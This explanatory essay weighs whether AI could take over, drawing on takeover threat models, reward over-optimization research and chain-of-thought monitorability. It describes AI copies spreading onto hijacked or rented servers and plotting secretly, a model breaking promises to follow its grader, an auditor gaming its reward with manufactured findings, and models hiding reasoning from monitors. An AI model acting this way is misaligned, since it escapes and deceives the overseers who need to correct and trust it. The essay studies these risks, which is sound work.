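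When the amount of hardware is fixed, whether a takeover is possible depends on how efficiently AI can use it. Karnofsky considers a world in which people cautiously run human-level AI on only a tiny share of their computers. The researcher Carl Shulman calls the remaining computers "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some human allies and start earning money to rent more machines in the allies' names.

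Whether an AI could spread by copying itself onto rented computers may depend on its running costs. Suppose a GPU rents for $2 an hour and each copy can earn $15 an hour without attracting attention. A copy that needs ten GPUs costs $20 an hour to run, so it loses money and can't spread this way. An equally skilled copy that needs a tenth of a GPU costs 20 cents an hour, so an hour's earnings pay for 75 hours of running time. In a data centre that someone else pays for, each copy would be as dangerous as the other. Where copies have to cover their own rent, only the second kind can multiply, at least until so many compete for the same jobs that their pay falls. An AI could avoid rent by stealing computers, but one that needs ten closely connected GPUs can't make much use of ten thousand hijacked laptops.

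### Speed, numbers and quality

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways for a mind to be superhuman. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarizes them. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is best at tasks they can divide among themselves. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things other animals can't.

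Extra computers most directly increase the number of copies of a system that can run at once. Speed depends on how fast a single chain of thought can run, and running a second copy in another data centre does not shorten the first copy's calculation. Quality is even harder to improve by adding computers. Repeated attempts help where somebody can recognise a good answer, but not when the task is far beyond the ability of every copy.

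Bostrom thinks each kind of superintelligence could eventually create the others, so all three have the same "indirect reach" even if they start out good at different things. A large population of ordinary AI researchers, for example, might build a faster or cleverer system. Karnofsky's population might not count as a collective superintelligence at first. The definition in EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* requires a group to vastly outperform every current cognitive system across many general domains, and current systems include large human organisations.

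Speed alone could make a system formidable. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes Bostrom's estimate that a mind running 10,000 times as fast as a human brain could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, a mind would do about 900 years' worth of human thinking in an eight-hour day.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected that running faster only saves time, since a slower system could eventually do the same things. He also noted that elephants have larger brains than mice but aren't superintelligent compared with them. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that saving time is what makes such a system dangerous. A group of AI scientists with a millionfold speed advantage could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 250,000 years in three months. This is a good answer to Davis about thinking, but not about everything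 a takeover involves. MIRI concedes that if a discovery requires a new particle accelerator, the time it takes to build one may matter more than how fast the scientists think.

### Calling a limited model many times

Karnofsky's copies are each as capable as a person. The pseudonymous writer Veedrac imagines a much more limited system in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022). A developer has built a text-predicting model that has good intuition but no goals or memory. Each call to it produces the equivalent of about ten seconds of coherent human thought. The developer asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests some online shops. When the developer asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that calls the model for a list of ideas, calls it again to turn each idea into code, and runs the code.

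Veedrac's developer doesn't run the program, but the essay describes what might happen if someone did. It might crash, or order far too many paperclips. It might also write a better version of itself, which would make more calls and write more programs, until a swarm of them had spread across the local computers. Many of these programs would repeat each other's searches and waste most of their compute. Eventually one branch would start recording its results in a database, get much further than the others and shut them down.

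The model is no cleverer at the end of the story than at the beginning. The extra power comes from calling it many times and from the programs that organise those calls. Veedrac concludes that a system can be dangerous without hidden desires, because the best answer to an ordinary request may be to build an agent. Brute force is only part of the explanation, though, because the wasteful swarm lasts just long enough to produce a more efficient branch, which then takes over.

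One commenter complained that Veedrac had started from a high-level intuition and then built an elaborate explanation that looked like an argument. The commenter also thought that agency and optimization power were clearly not independent, on any reasonable definition of the two. The first complaint has some force, because Veedrac passes quickly over errors. Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. Without any checks, the plan works about once in 23,000 attempts. If the system catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the plan works 37% of the time.

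Veedrac assumes good error handling, arguing that any sufficiently smart model would foresee that programs fail. This assumption is reasonable for a crash, which is easy to detect, but less reasonable for an attempt to bribe the wrong official. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex are now designed to call a model repeatedly and run tests to catch mistakes. The basic mechanism is therefore ordinary engineering, but the escalation from paperclips to a self-improving swarm is still hypothetical.

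### Work that can't be divided

A large population also has to share out its work. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the gain from adding processors depends on how much of a job has to happen in sequence. If n workers can divide a share p of the job equally, and the rest has to follow one step after another, then:

speedup = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ n]

| Workers | 50% can be divided | 95% | 99% |
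|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 times as fast | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 19.6 | 91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 100 |

If workers can divide 95% of a job among themselves, 100 of them finish it 16.8 times as fast as one would, and a million finish it only about 20 times as fast. The same formula gives the sixfold limit on AI research that includes two months of experiments.

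Suppose one agent working at human speed would need 20 years to prepare a takeover, and one of those years consists of steps that must be done in order. A million copies would still need a year. If each copy ran ten times as fast, they would need only about five weeks, provided the steps consisted of thinking and not of waiting for a factory to deliver. Speed can therefore shorten the sequential steps, which adding copies can't do, and this leaves defenders much less time to react.

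Amdahl's formula assumes that coordinating workers takes no time or effort, but in human organisations it does. *Superintelligence 5* points out that a person who worked ten times as fast could find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. Companies can also be slow to act as a whole. The retailer Target can plan its security far better than any one employee could, but when somebody steals chewing gum, it responds no faster or more cleverly than the employee at the door.

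In the discussion of that guide, one commenter used the history of science to argue that extra minds add almost nothing. The commenter estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so the total number of advances stayed roughly the same. They blamed poor organisation, since scientists can't read most of what others publish.

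Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A physicist who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said that the first experiments, which won a Nobel Prize, were fairly simple. Within a few years, a publishable experiment required stacking several fragile layers almost perfectly and then destroying the material underneath. The physicist also doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. This is a good reply, because the total could stay flat even if the extra scientists were needed to solve harder problems. But it doesn't support the expectation that a population of AI scientists would produce discoveries in proportion to its size.

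AI copies might lose less to coordination than people do. Bostrom notes that they could share memories and goals. Some work that would help a takeover is also easy to divide, since a million copies can look for security holes in a million different programs. Having many copies is therefore likely to help more with breaking into computers than with developing a new weapon.

### Learning without rehearsal

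An AI could practise parts of a takeover, for example by attacking test networks or negotiating in simulations, but it could not rehearse all of it. An AI takeover has never happened, and a failed attempt would probably alert everyone. A system that learns only from thousands of failures would therefore struggle. Kokotajlo's worry about an AI that leads an army without much practice also applies here.

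In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished two ways for an AI to become good at many tasks. In the task-based approach, developers train it extensively on each task separately. In the generalization-based approach, the AI applies what it has already learned to tasks it has hardly practised. Ngo expected the second approach to matter most for jobs such as running a company, which involve many kinds of decisions and can't be practised millions of times. A takeover seems to be that kind of job.

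François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, included a similar idea in his definition of intelligence. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that in 2019 he proposed measuring general intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how efficiently a system learns new skills. By this standard, a general who needs a million practice wars before winning is less intelligent than one who needs only one. The first general may still be the more dangerous opponent if someone can supply the practice wars.

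ARC-AGI-3 introduces a test of the same name, which consists of small puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares. The player receives no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games, often within a few minutes.

The score counts the moves a player makes. If a typical successful person needs h moves to complete a level and the AI needs a, then the AI's score for the level, apart from a small bonus for beating the human figure, is:

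score = (h ÷ a)²

An AI that needs twice as many moves as a person gets 25%, and one that needs 100 moves where a person needs 10 gets 1%. The official test stops the AI at five times the human number of moves, so random attempts earn almost nothing. However, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that internal computation does not count against the score. The score measures how much experience an AI needs, regardless of how long it thinks between moves.

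In March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, and the leading models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored less. The low scores were partly a memory problem. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and compress that reasoning as it grew long.

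In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes that it writes for itself. With an adapter that preserves its reasoning between moves, it reached 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer moves than the median tested person on 96% of levels. It also gives the scores and costs at different levels of reasoning effort:

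| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | With preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The test cost less when Astra thought for longer, because it finished the games in fewer moves and so needed fewer calls. Astra matched people's efficiency with moves, but its best run still cost about $340 per game across the 55 games in the test set, which is high by human standards.

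In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, adds that it needed the adapter to do so. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Faisal also reports a score of 72.56% for the winning entry in a separate competition, whose systems can run offline. This is a reason to doubt that this kind of learning requires giant data centres, although the entrants built their systems for this particular test.

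In her September report, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) credited the first Astra's near-perfect result to the software around the model. This makes little difference for judging danger, because an adapter that lets a model remember its own reasoning is useful for more than puzzles, and anybody using an AI for a long and difficult project would presumably want it to have a memory.

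A better reason for caution is that the games are short, have no human opponents and give clear feedback. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model impressive but expects it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Developers may also train a model on large numbers of similar puzzles. The foundation suspects that this happened with its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' usual colour code in its reasoning, although nobody had mentioned the tests or the code to it.

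Even with these reservations, it would be hard to argue that AI can't take over because it needs too much practice in every new situation. The results also show that a model can learn quickly from new experience even if its training was inefficient. Developers trained these models on vastly more text than any person could read, and the models can now learn a new game in fewer moves than most people. If that ability extends to messier situations, inefficient training on a large scale could produce the data efficiency that a takeover needs.

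### Power that doesn't come from thinking

All of this assumes that thinking decides who wins a contest for control, which several critics doubt. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Vinding says writers on AI confuse cognitive ability with the ability to achieve goals in general. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. People might improve the machines sooner, but many machines already reach 15 to 40% of the efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency couldn't be doubled more than a couple of times. Vinding adds that computing power has grown exponentially for decades without making the economy grow any faster.

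These are good reasons to doubt that clever software would quickly produce explosive economic growth, but weaker reasons to rule out a takeover, which would require controlling the existing power stations rather than building better ones. Vinding finds a takeover extremely hard to imagine too, because so many people have to cooperate to keep modern technology running.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes a related case in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge other people accumulated and institutions that let strangers cooperate. Within a single society, intelligence seems to matter less than one might think. Americans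 with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than those of average intelligence.

Grace's criticism applies mainly to a small number of very clever AIs. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century. We shouldn't expect an AI slightly cleverer than von Neumann to match the whole project by itself. But Karnofsky imagines enough AIs to replace the project's workforce. If the project took 300,000 person-years, his 317 million years of work would be enough for about a thousand such projects, though the AIs would still have to get uranium and build the factories.

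Grace accepts that quantity may be decisive. She writes that AIs with slightly more total ability than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while AIs as capable as a million human civilizations probably could. She points out that only some of their work would go towards a takeover. Suppose a data centre runs 10 million agents, and 1% of them want control and can secretly spend 1% of their time on getting it. That is equivalent to 1,000 agents plotting full-time. If each agent needed a hundredth of the compute, the same data centre could run the equivalent of 100,000 full-time plotters, about as many people as the Manhattan Project employed.

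Grace also applies the usual argument for AI danger to corporations. Their goals differ from the public's, they can do far more than any individual, and they seek power, yet hardly anyone expects them to destroy humanity. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* answers that corporations are superintelligent only in a limited sense, because Bostrom had far more powerful groups in mind. It may matter more that a corporation depends on human employees, who can refuse an order or report it to the police, while a population of AIs might not need people for most of its work. Grace acknowledges that this might explain why corporations are less dangerous, but says that the argument about AI should then include it.

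If we measure power by who wins and then call that power intelligence, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived, as Patel (2026) points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. Patel thinks powerful people owe their position mostly to authority and trust, which persuade others to work with them. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, and doesn't expect a single AI to outthink humanity.

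This argument counts against a takeover by a lone genius, but hardly against one by large numbers of AIs. A commenter replied that human groups must bring together people with different talents, such as scientists who understand technology and politicians who can command loyalty. An AI might have both kinds of ability, and thousands of nearly identical copies could then work towards the same end. Both the commenter and Karnofsky assume that the copies would share a goal and trust one another, and neither gives much evidence for this.

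People could also limit how much authority AIs have. Grace suggests that AIs may own no property, have no legal rights and receive no wages, so that the profits from their work go to human owners. Karnofsky expects companies to use AIs throughout the economy because it is profitable, perhaps giving them direct control of robots and weapons. An inefficient AI with that kind of access would already have resources that an efficient AI without it would have to earn or steal.

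## Does harm from a flawed objective depend on how hard it is pursued?

An AI that has legitimate authority, and doesn't want more, can still do harm by pursuing the wrong thing. A company that lets an AI run its advertising wants satisfied customers, but it may tell the AI to maximize clicks because clicks are easier to count. Clicks are a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Developers of language models have the same problem. They ask people which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict those choices, and train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

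Suppose a chatbot writes several answers to a question and a reward model picks one. One answer in 1,000 cites invented studies. The reward model scores such answers above any honest one, but they are worth −50 points to the user. The best honest answer is worth 10 points more for each tenfold increase in the number of answers.

| Answers compared | Chance that invented studies win | Average true value |
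|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 1% | 9 |
| 100 | 10% | 13 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −21 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | −50 |

The winner's proxy score increases with each row of the table, while its true value rises a little and then collapses. These figures don't depend on what an answer costs. A company that pays a dollar per answer gets the same result from 1,000 answers as one that pays a cent, but it would spend $1,000 on each question instead of $10, so it would probably stop much earlier. Efficiency can therefore increase the harm by making it cheap to generate so many answers that the winner's true value falls.

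### Choosing at random from the best actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a way to limit the damage without knowing what is wrong with the proxy. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. An ordinary maximizer takes the action that scores highest on the proxy. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a trusted set of actions, such as the trades a human broker might make. It ranks them by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If q is 1, it imitates the broker, and as q shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximizer that can choose only trusted actions.

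The guarantee takes one line to derive. Let D(a) be the chance of action a in the trusted set, Q(a) the chance that the quantilizer picks it, and c(a) its hidden cost, which can't be negative. Throwing away everything outside the best fraction q makes the remaining actions at most 1/q times as likely as before, so Q(a) is never more than D(a) ÷ q. Adding up over all actions gives:

expected cost = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ [D(a) ÷ q] × c(a) = (1 ÷ q) × expected cost of the trusted set

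Suppose the broker is equally likely to make any of 1,000 trades, one of which would cause a crash that costs $1 billion. The broker's expected cost is $1 million. With q at 0.1, the quantilizer picks at random from the top 100 trades. Even if the disastrous trade ranks first, where a maximizer would always pick it, the quantilizer picks it only one time in 100, for an expected cost of $10 million.

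Each extra bit of selection halves q and so doubles the bound. The formula doesn't include the compute used for selection, so the bound is the same whether the ranking takes a second on a phone or a week in a data centre.

Blind sampling has a similar guarantee. An action a can be the best of n samples only if it is among them, and the chance of that is at most n × D(a), so the expected harm is at most n times that of a single sample. For the random antenna program, which tested a billion shapes, this guarantee is very weak. The guided program needed only 1,000 tests, but it has no such guarantee. It used each result to choose the next test, so it could quickly reach a shape that random sampling would almost never produce, which means that a small number of tests is not evidence of safety.

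The quantilizer's guarantee is useful only if the trusted set is safe enough, because the quantilizer can multiply the risk of the broker's own trades by up to ten. The guarantee also assumes that an action does the same harm whoever takes it. One broker who sells a bank's shares does little harm, but 10,000 copies of an AI that all sell at once might cause a panic. Finally, the bound covers only a single choice. A quantilizer that makes ten choices in a row, each with q at 0.1, can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10 billion times as likely as it was for the broker.

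The same arithmetic also limits the benefits. If human researchers would find a cure for a disease in one attempt out of a billion, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 would find it in at most ten out of a billion. Getting results far beyond what the trusted set offers requires a smaller q, which weakens the guarantee against harm.

### How far can a model move before it gets worse?

The best-known measurements of over-optimization come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people to label pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimized a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model. The two optimization methods were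 best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, and reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

They measured how far each method had moved the model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If Q is the original model's probability for each answer and P is the new one, then:

KL = Σ P × log(P ÷ Q)

It is zero when the two models behave identically. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A quantilizer that makes every remaining action exactly 1/q times as likely has moved log(1/q), or 2.3 nats when q is 0.1. For best-of-n, the formula is:

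KL = log n − (n − 1) ÷ n

That is 1.4 nats for the best of 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000.

The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of KL, Gao and colleagues fitted two curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

α sets the score's initial rise, and β sets how strongly over-optimization then lowers the score. Both depend on the method and the proxy, and proxies trained on more data gave better gold scores. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000, so its fit beyond 1,000 was a prediction.

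With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. It returns to its starting value at d = 5, which takes about 200 billion. Hardly anyone would get that far, because blind sampling needs so much computation. In reinforcement learning without a penalty on distance, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a developer can reach a large d without an exponential increase in computation.

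But reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL distance than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it, and its gold score eventually peaked higher. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores. A model can move a long way in KL by changing its phrasing, which may affect neither score, while a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behaviour. A KL limit of 10 nats might therefore be far too loose for one method and needlessly strict for another.

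Gao and colleagues found little sign that a more capable language model exploits a proxy's mistakes more. They compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one performed better overall and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Both models are much smaller than current systems, so this is weak evidence about those systems.

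The rise and fall also appears when developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold model and found that the reinforcement-learning curve fitted well. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well, so the general pattern is better established than either exact formula.

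### A better proxy allows harder optimization

The safe amount of optimization also depends on how much the proxy has learned about what people want. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the true gain from M comparisons between answers and a KL budget of K. Roughly, it is:

true gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(pM)})

Here σ is how much the answers vary in true quality, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds log(pM), moving further no longer improves true quality, and the model may exploit the proxy's errors.

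They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons (M). The best true gain rose with the square root of log M, as predicted, though for the smallest proxy log M itself fitted about as well. Either way, the gain grows slowly with more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the square root of log M by only 1.4. Doubling the number of comparisons raises log(pM) by 0.7 nats, which justifies at most about twice as many samples.

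Aouad and colleagues found the same pattern with best-of-n and with an idealized form of reinforcement learning, while Gao and colleagues saw a large difference between methods. The idealization may explain the apparent conflict. It only reweighted 8,192 answers that the original model had already written, whereas real reinforcement learning can teach a model to write answers it would almost never have produced.

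### Rare but enormous errors

Errors in a proxy do not always make the true result worse. If the proxy equals the true value plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, harder optimization wastes some effort but never lowers the true value on average. When the noise varies as much as the true value does, the true value rises on average by half of any gain in the proxy score. Gao and colleagues pointed out that their gold scores fell, so their proxies must have had errors of some other kind.

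*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines reward errors that are usually small but occasionally enormous. Such errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Developers often keep a model close to its original behaviour by penalizing KL divergence, which measures how far its outputs have shifted. But if the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward with very little divergence by making a few wildly overrated answers slightly more likely.

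Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1 ÷ t². A model could raise its average reward by at least 10 in either of these ways:

| Size of error exploited | Original chance | New chance | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 nats |
| Over 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 nats |

With the larger errors, the model behaves as before in 99,999 answers out of 100,000, so its average usefulness hardly changes. "Catastrophic" here means that the optimization achieves nothing for the user, even though the measured reward is very high. The rare answers might themselves be harmful, but the theorem doesn't require it.

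A quantilizer gives a stronger guarantee than a limit on KL. Exploiting errors over 1,000 makes the overrated answers 10,000 times as likely, with a KL of only 0.08 nats. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 can't make any action more than ten times as likely. KL is an average over everything the model does, so it can stay small even when a rare action becomes far more likely.

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true value, loosening the KL penalty makes the true value grow without limit, as long as answers can be arbitrarily good. Pursuing a flawed objective harder can thus be useless or extremely beneficial, depending on how its errors are distributed.

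They also tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts and searched for texts that would get unusually high rewards. Most of the results looked light-tailed. The best text from the search scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but a language model would almost never write it. Using it in 1% of answers would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by about 0.02. With the same KL divergence, a developer could pick the best of about 1.7 million ordinary answers.

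This is reassuring about those two reward models, but the errors may not be independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues think that in practice they usually aren't. In the chatbot example, invented studies raise the proxy score where the true value is low, and they can do harm without any enormous errors in the score. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured may have had a similar cause. Rewards from the outside world could also behave differently from a learned score. If a company rewarded an AI for its trading profits, one fraudulent deal might earn more reward than a thousand honest ones. A cap on the reward would prevent the heavy-tailed problem, but not the invented studies.

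Changing the form of the reward can also help. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Anthropic model, Haiku 4.5, to find hidden bad behaviour in other models. They first tried two ways of scoring each investigation on its own, and both times the auditor learned to game the reward by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and included some target models that had no hidden bad behaviour. Audit quality improved steadily over three passes through the training data and reached 72.7, above the 68.0 of the much larger Opus 4.6. In this case, replacing the objective helped more than pursuing the old one less hard would have.

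### Longer training can change what a model pursues

A long training run may also change how a model pursues reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward-hacking means doing something unintended that scores highly, while reward-seeking means working out what would score highly and acting on it. A model that could fake a passing test, but refrains because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking it. It behaves well, but might stop if it concluded that nobody was checking.

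Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by training two copies of the same model on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other, the preferences were reversed. If each copy then wrote code in the style its grader supposedly preferred, the model was following the grader rather than the users.

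They applied the method to four stages of a single reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. The model sided with the grader more often as the run went on, but its choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The documents described a grader that rewarded either finishing the task or honesty, and said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the other.

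| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | When the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The later model was much less honest with a bad grader but more honest with a good one. More training made the model's honesty depend more on the grader, so a flaw in the grader would do more damage later in the run.

These results come from one run and mostly short coding tasks, and the released o3 also had safety training. Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations, such as later models absorbing the documents better, and found none that accounted for the change. But training on invented documents may alter a model in other ways. In an independent attempt, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) used the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and found no such effect. Olmo may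 lack the tendency, or the method may have failed to detect it. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be ambiguous in this way, because they had needed many adjustments to get reliable measurements.

The experiment also did not test efficiency. The late model had more training than the early one, but nobody compared two runs that reached the same reward with different amounts of compute. With a method that needs half as many steps, reward-seeking might have less time to develop, or it might just develop twice as fast.

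One explanation for how an unrewarded habit spreads comes from evolutionary biology. Suppose a model tends to sound confident when it is right, so the 10% of its answers that sound confident succeed 60% of the time, while the others succeed 50% of the time. If each round of training multiplies an answer's frequency by its success rate and the correlation lasts, confident answers make up 12% of the total after one round, 41% after ten and 81% after twenty, even though training never rewards confidence itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this idea with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how a trait spreads from its correlation with reproductive success. In a toy model, traits correlated with reward became more common and negatively correlated traits became rarer. The paper's other experiments use small language models.

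Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for separating the pressures that make a trait more common during training. *Physics of RL* suggests, based on a toy model, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a developer has 10,000 training steps. If the developer uses them all on one kind of task, a trick that works only there can be reinforced as much as the habit of working out what the grader rewards. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 kinds of task, each local trick is reinforced for at most 100 steps, while the general habit can still be reinforced for all 10,000.

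The toy model suggests how reward-seeking could spread, but it doesn't establish how common it is in released models or how much harm it does. If more varied tasks encourage reward-seeking even when compute stays the same, as in the example, limiting training compute wouldn't by itself prevent it. A developer could stay within the limit and still add new kinds of task, which is an obvious way to make a model more broadly useful.

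## Is an inefficient system easier to oversee?

If nobody can write a flawless objective, people have to check what an AI does with the one it has. That seems easier when the AI is inefficient. If it needs hundreds of written steps to solve a problem, people can read those steps, and if it fails many times before it succeeds, they have many chances to notice what it is doing. But an overseer with limited time may miss the important steps among so many others.

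### Reading the reasoning

Leading language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. An ordinary transformer does a fixed number of rounds of calculation for each token it writes, so it can't complete a long series of steps that depend on one another while producing a single token. It has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person does long division on paper, and an overseer can read those results too.

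Suppose a model takes 1,200 small reasoning steps to complete a task, and uses 60 of them to work out how to cheat on a test.

| Steps the model can do per written line | Lines for the whole task | Lines needed for the cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 60 |
| 10 | 120 | 6 |
| 100 | 12 | None |

In the last row, all 60 steps fit between one line and the next, so the plan never has to appear in writing. The table doesn't include compute, and a model could reach the last row through an efficient design or through a huge network that uses a great deal of compute on every token. If two models do the same number of steps between lines, the one that wastes compute is no easier to oversee by reading what it writes than the efficient one.

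Experiments support the idea that models write down the reasoning they can't do silently. Researchers often test this by putting a hint about the answer into a question and checking whether the model uses the hint without mentioning it. Arav Dhoot repeated such a test on 11 models from six families and found, as an earlier study had, that the written reasoning was misleading mostly on easy tasks, where models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. This result is encouraging for catching complicated schemes, but which tasks are easy depends on the model, and next year's models may not need to write out reasoning that today's models do.

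Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied what moves that boundary in OpenAI's models. Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing, for example whether its actions will cause harm. They used two stand-ins for it, which were how well a model reasons without writing anything and how well it can control what its written reasoning looks like. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without writing, and some changes in architecture also helped. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss on predicted text:

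perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 4 is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers. If models with lower perplexity are better at reasoning silently, the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 probably brought an unusually fast rise in its models' ability to do so.

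draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the relationship and asks every leading developer to publish its own figures. The measure of silent ability would be the length of task that a model can complete without writing out its reasoning. This seems a reasonable request, since the developers already have the models. It would still measure only what a model can do. A model that could solve a problem silently may write out its reasoning anyway, and Wang and colleagues call both of their stand-ins imperfect. They nevertheless expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

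Looping is an architectural change in which a network passes each token through the same layers several times before writing the next one. It is close to brute force, because it gets more thought per token by using more compute per token. According to draganover, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses it. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes safety researchers' concern that Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned against a race into unmonitorability and co-written a 2025 position paper asking developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are.

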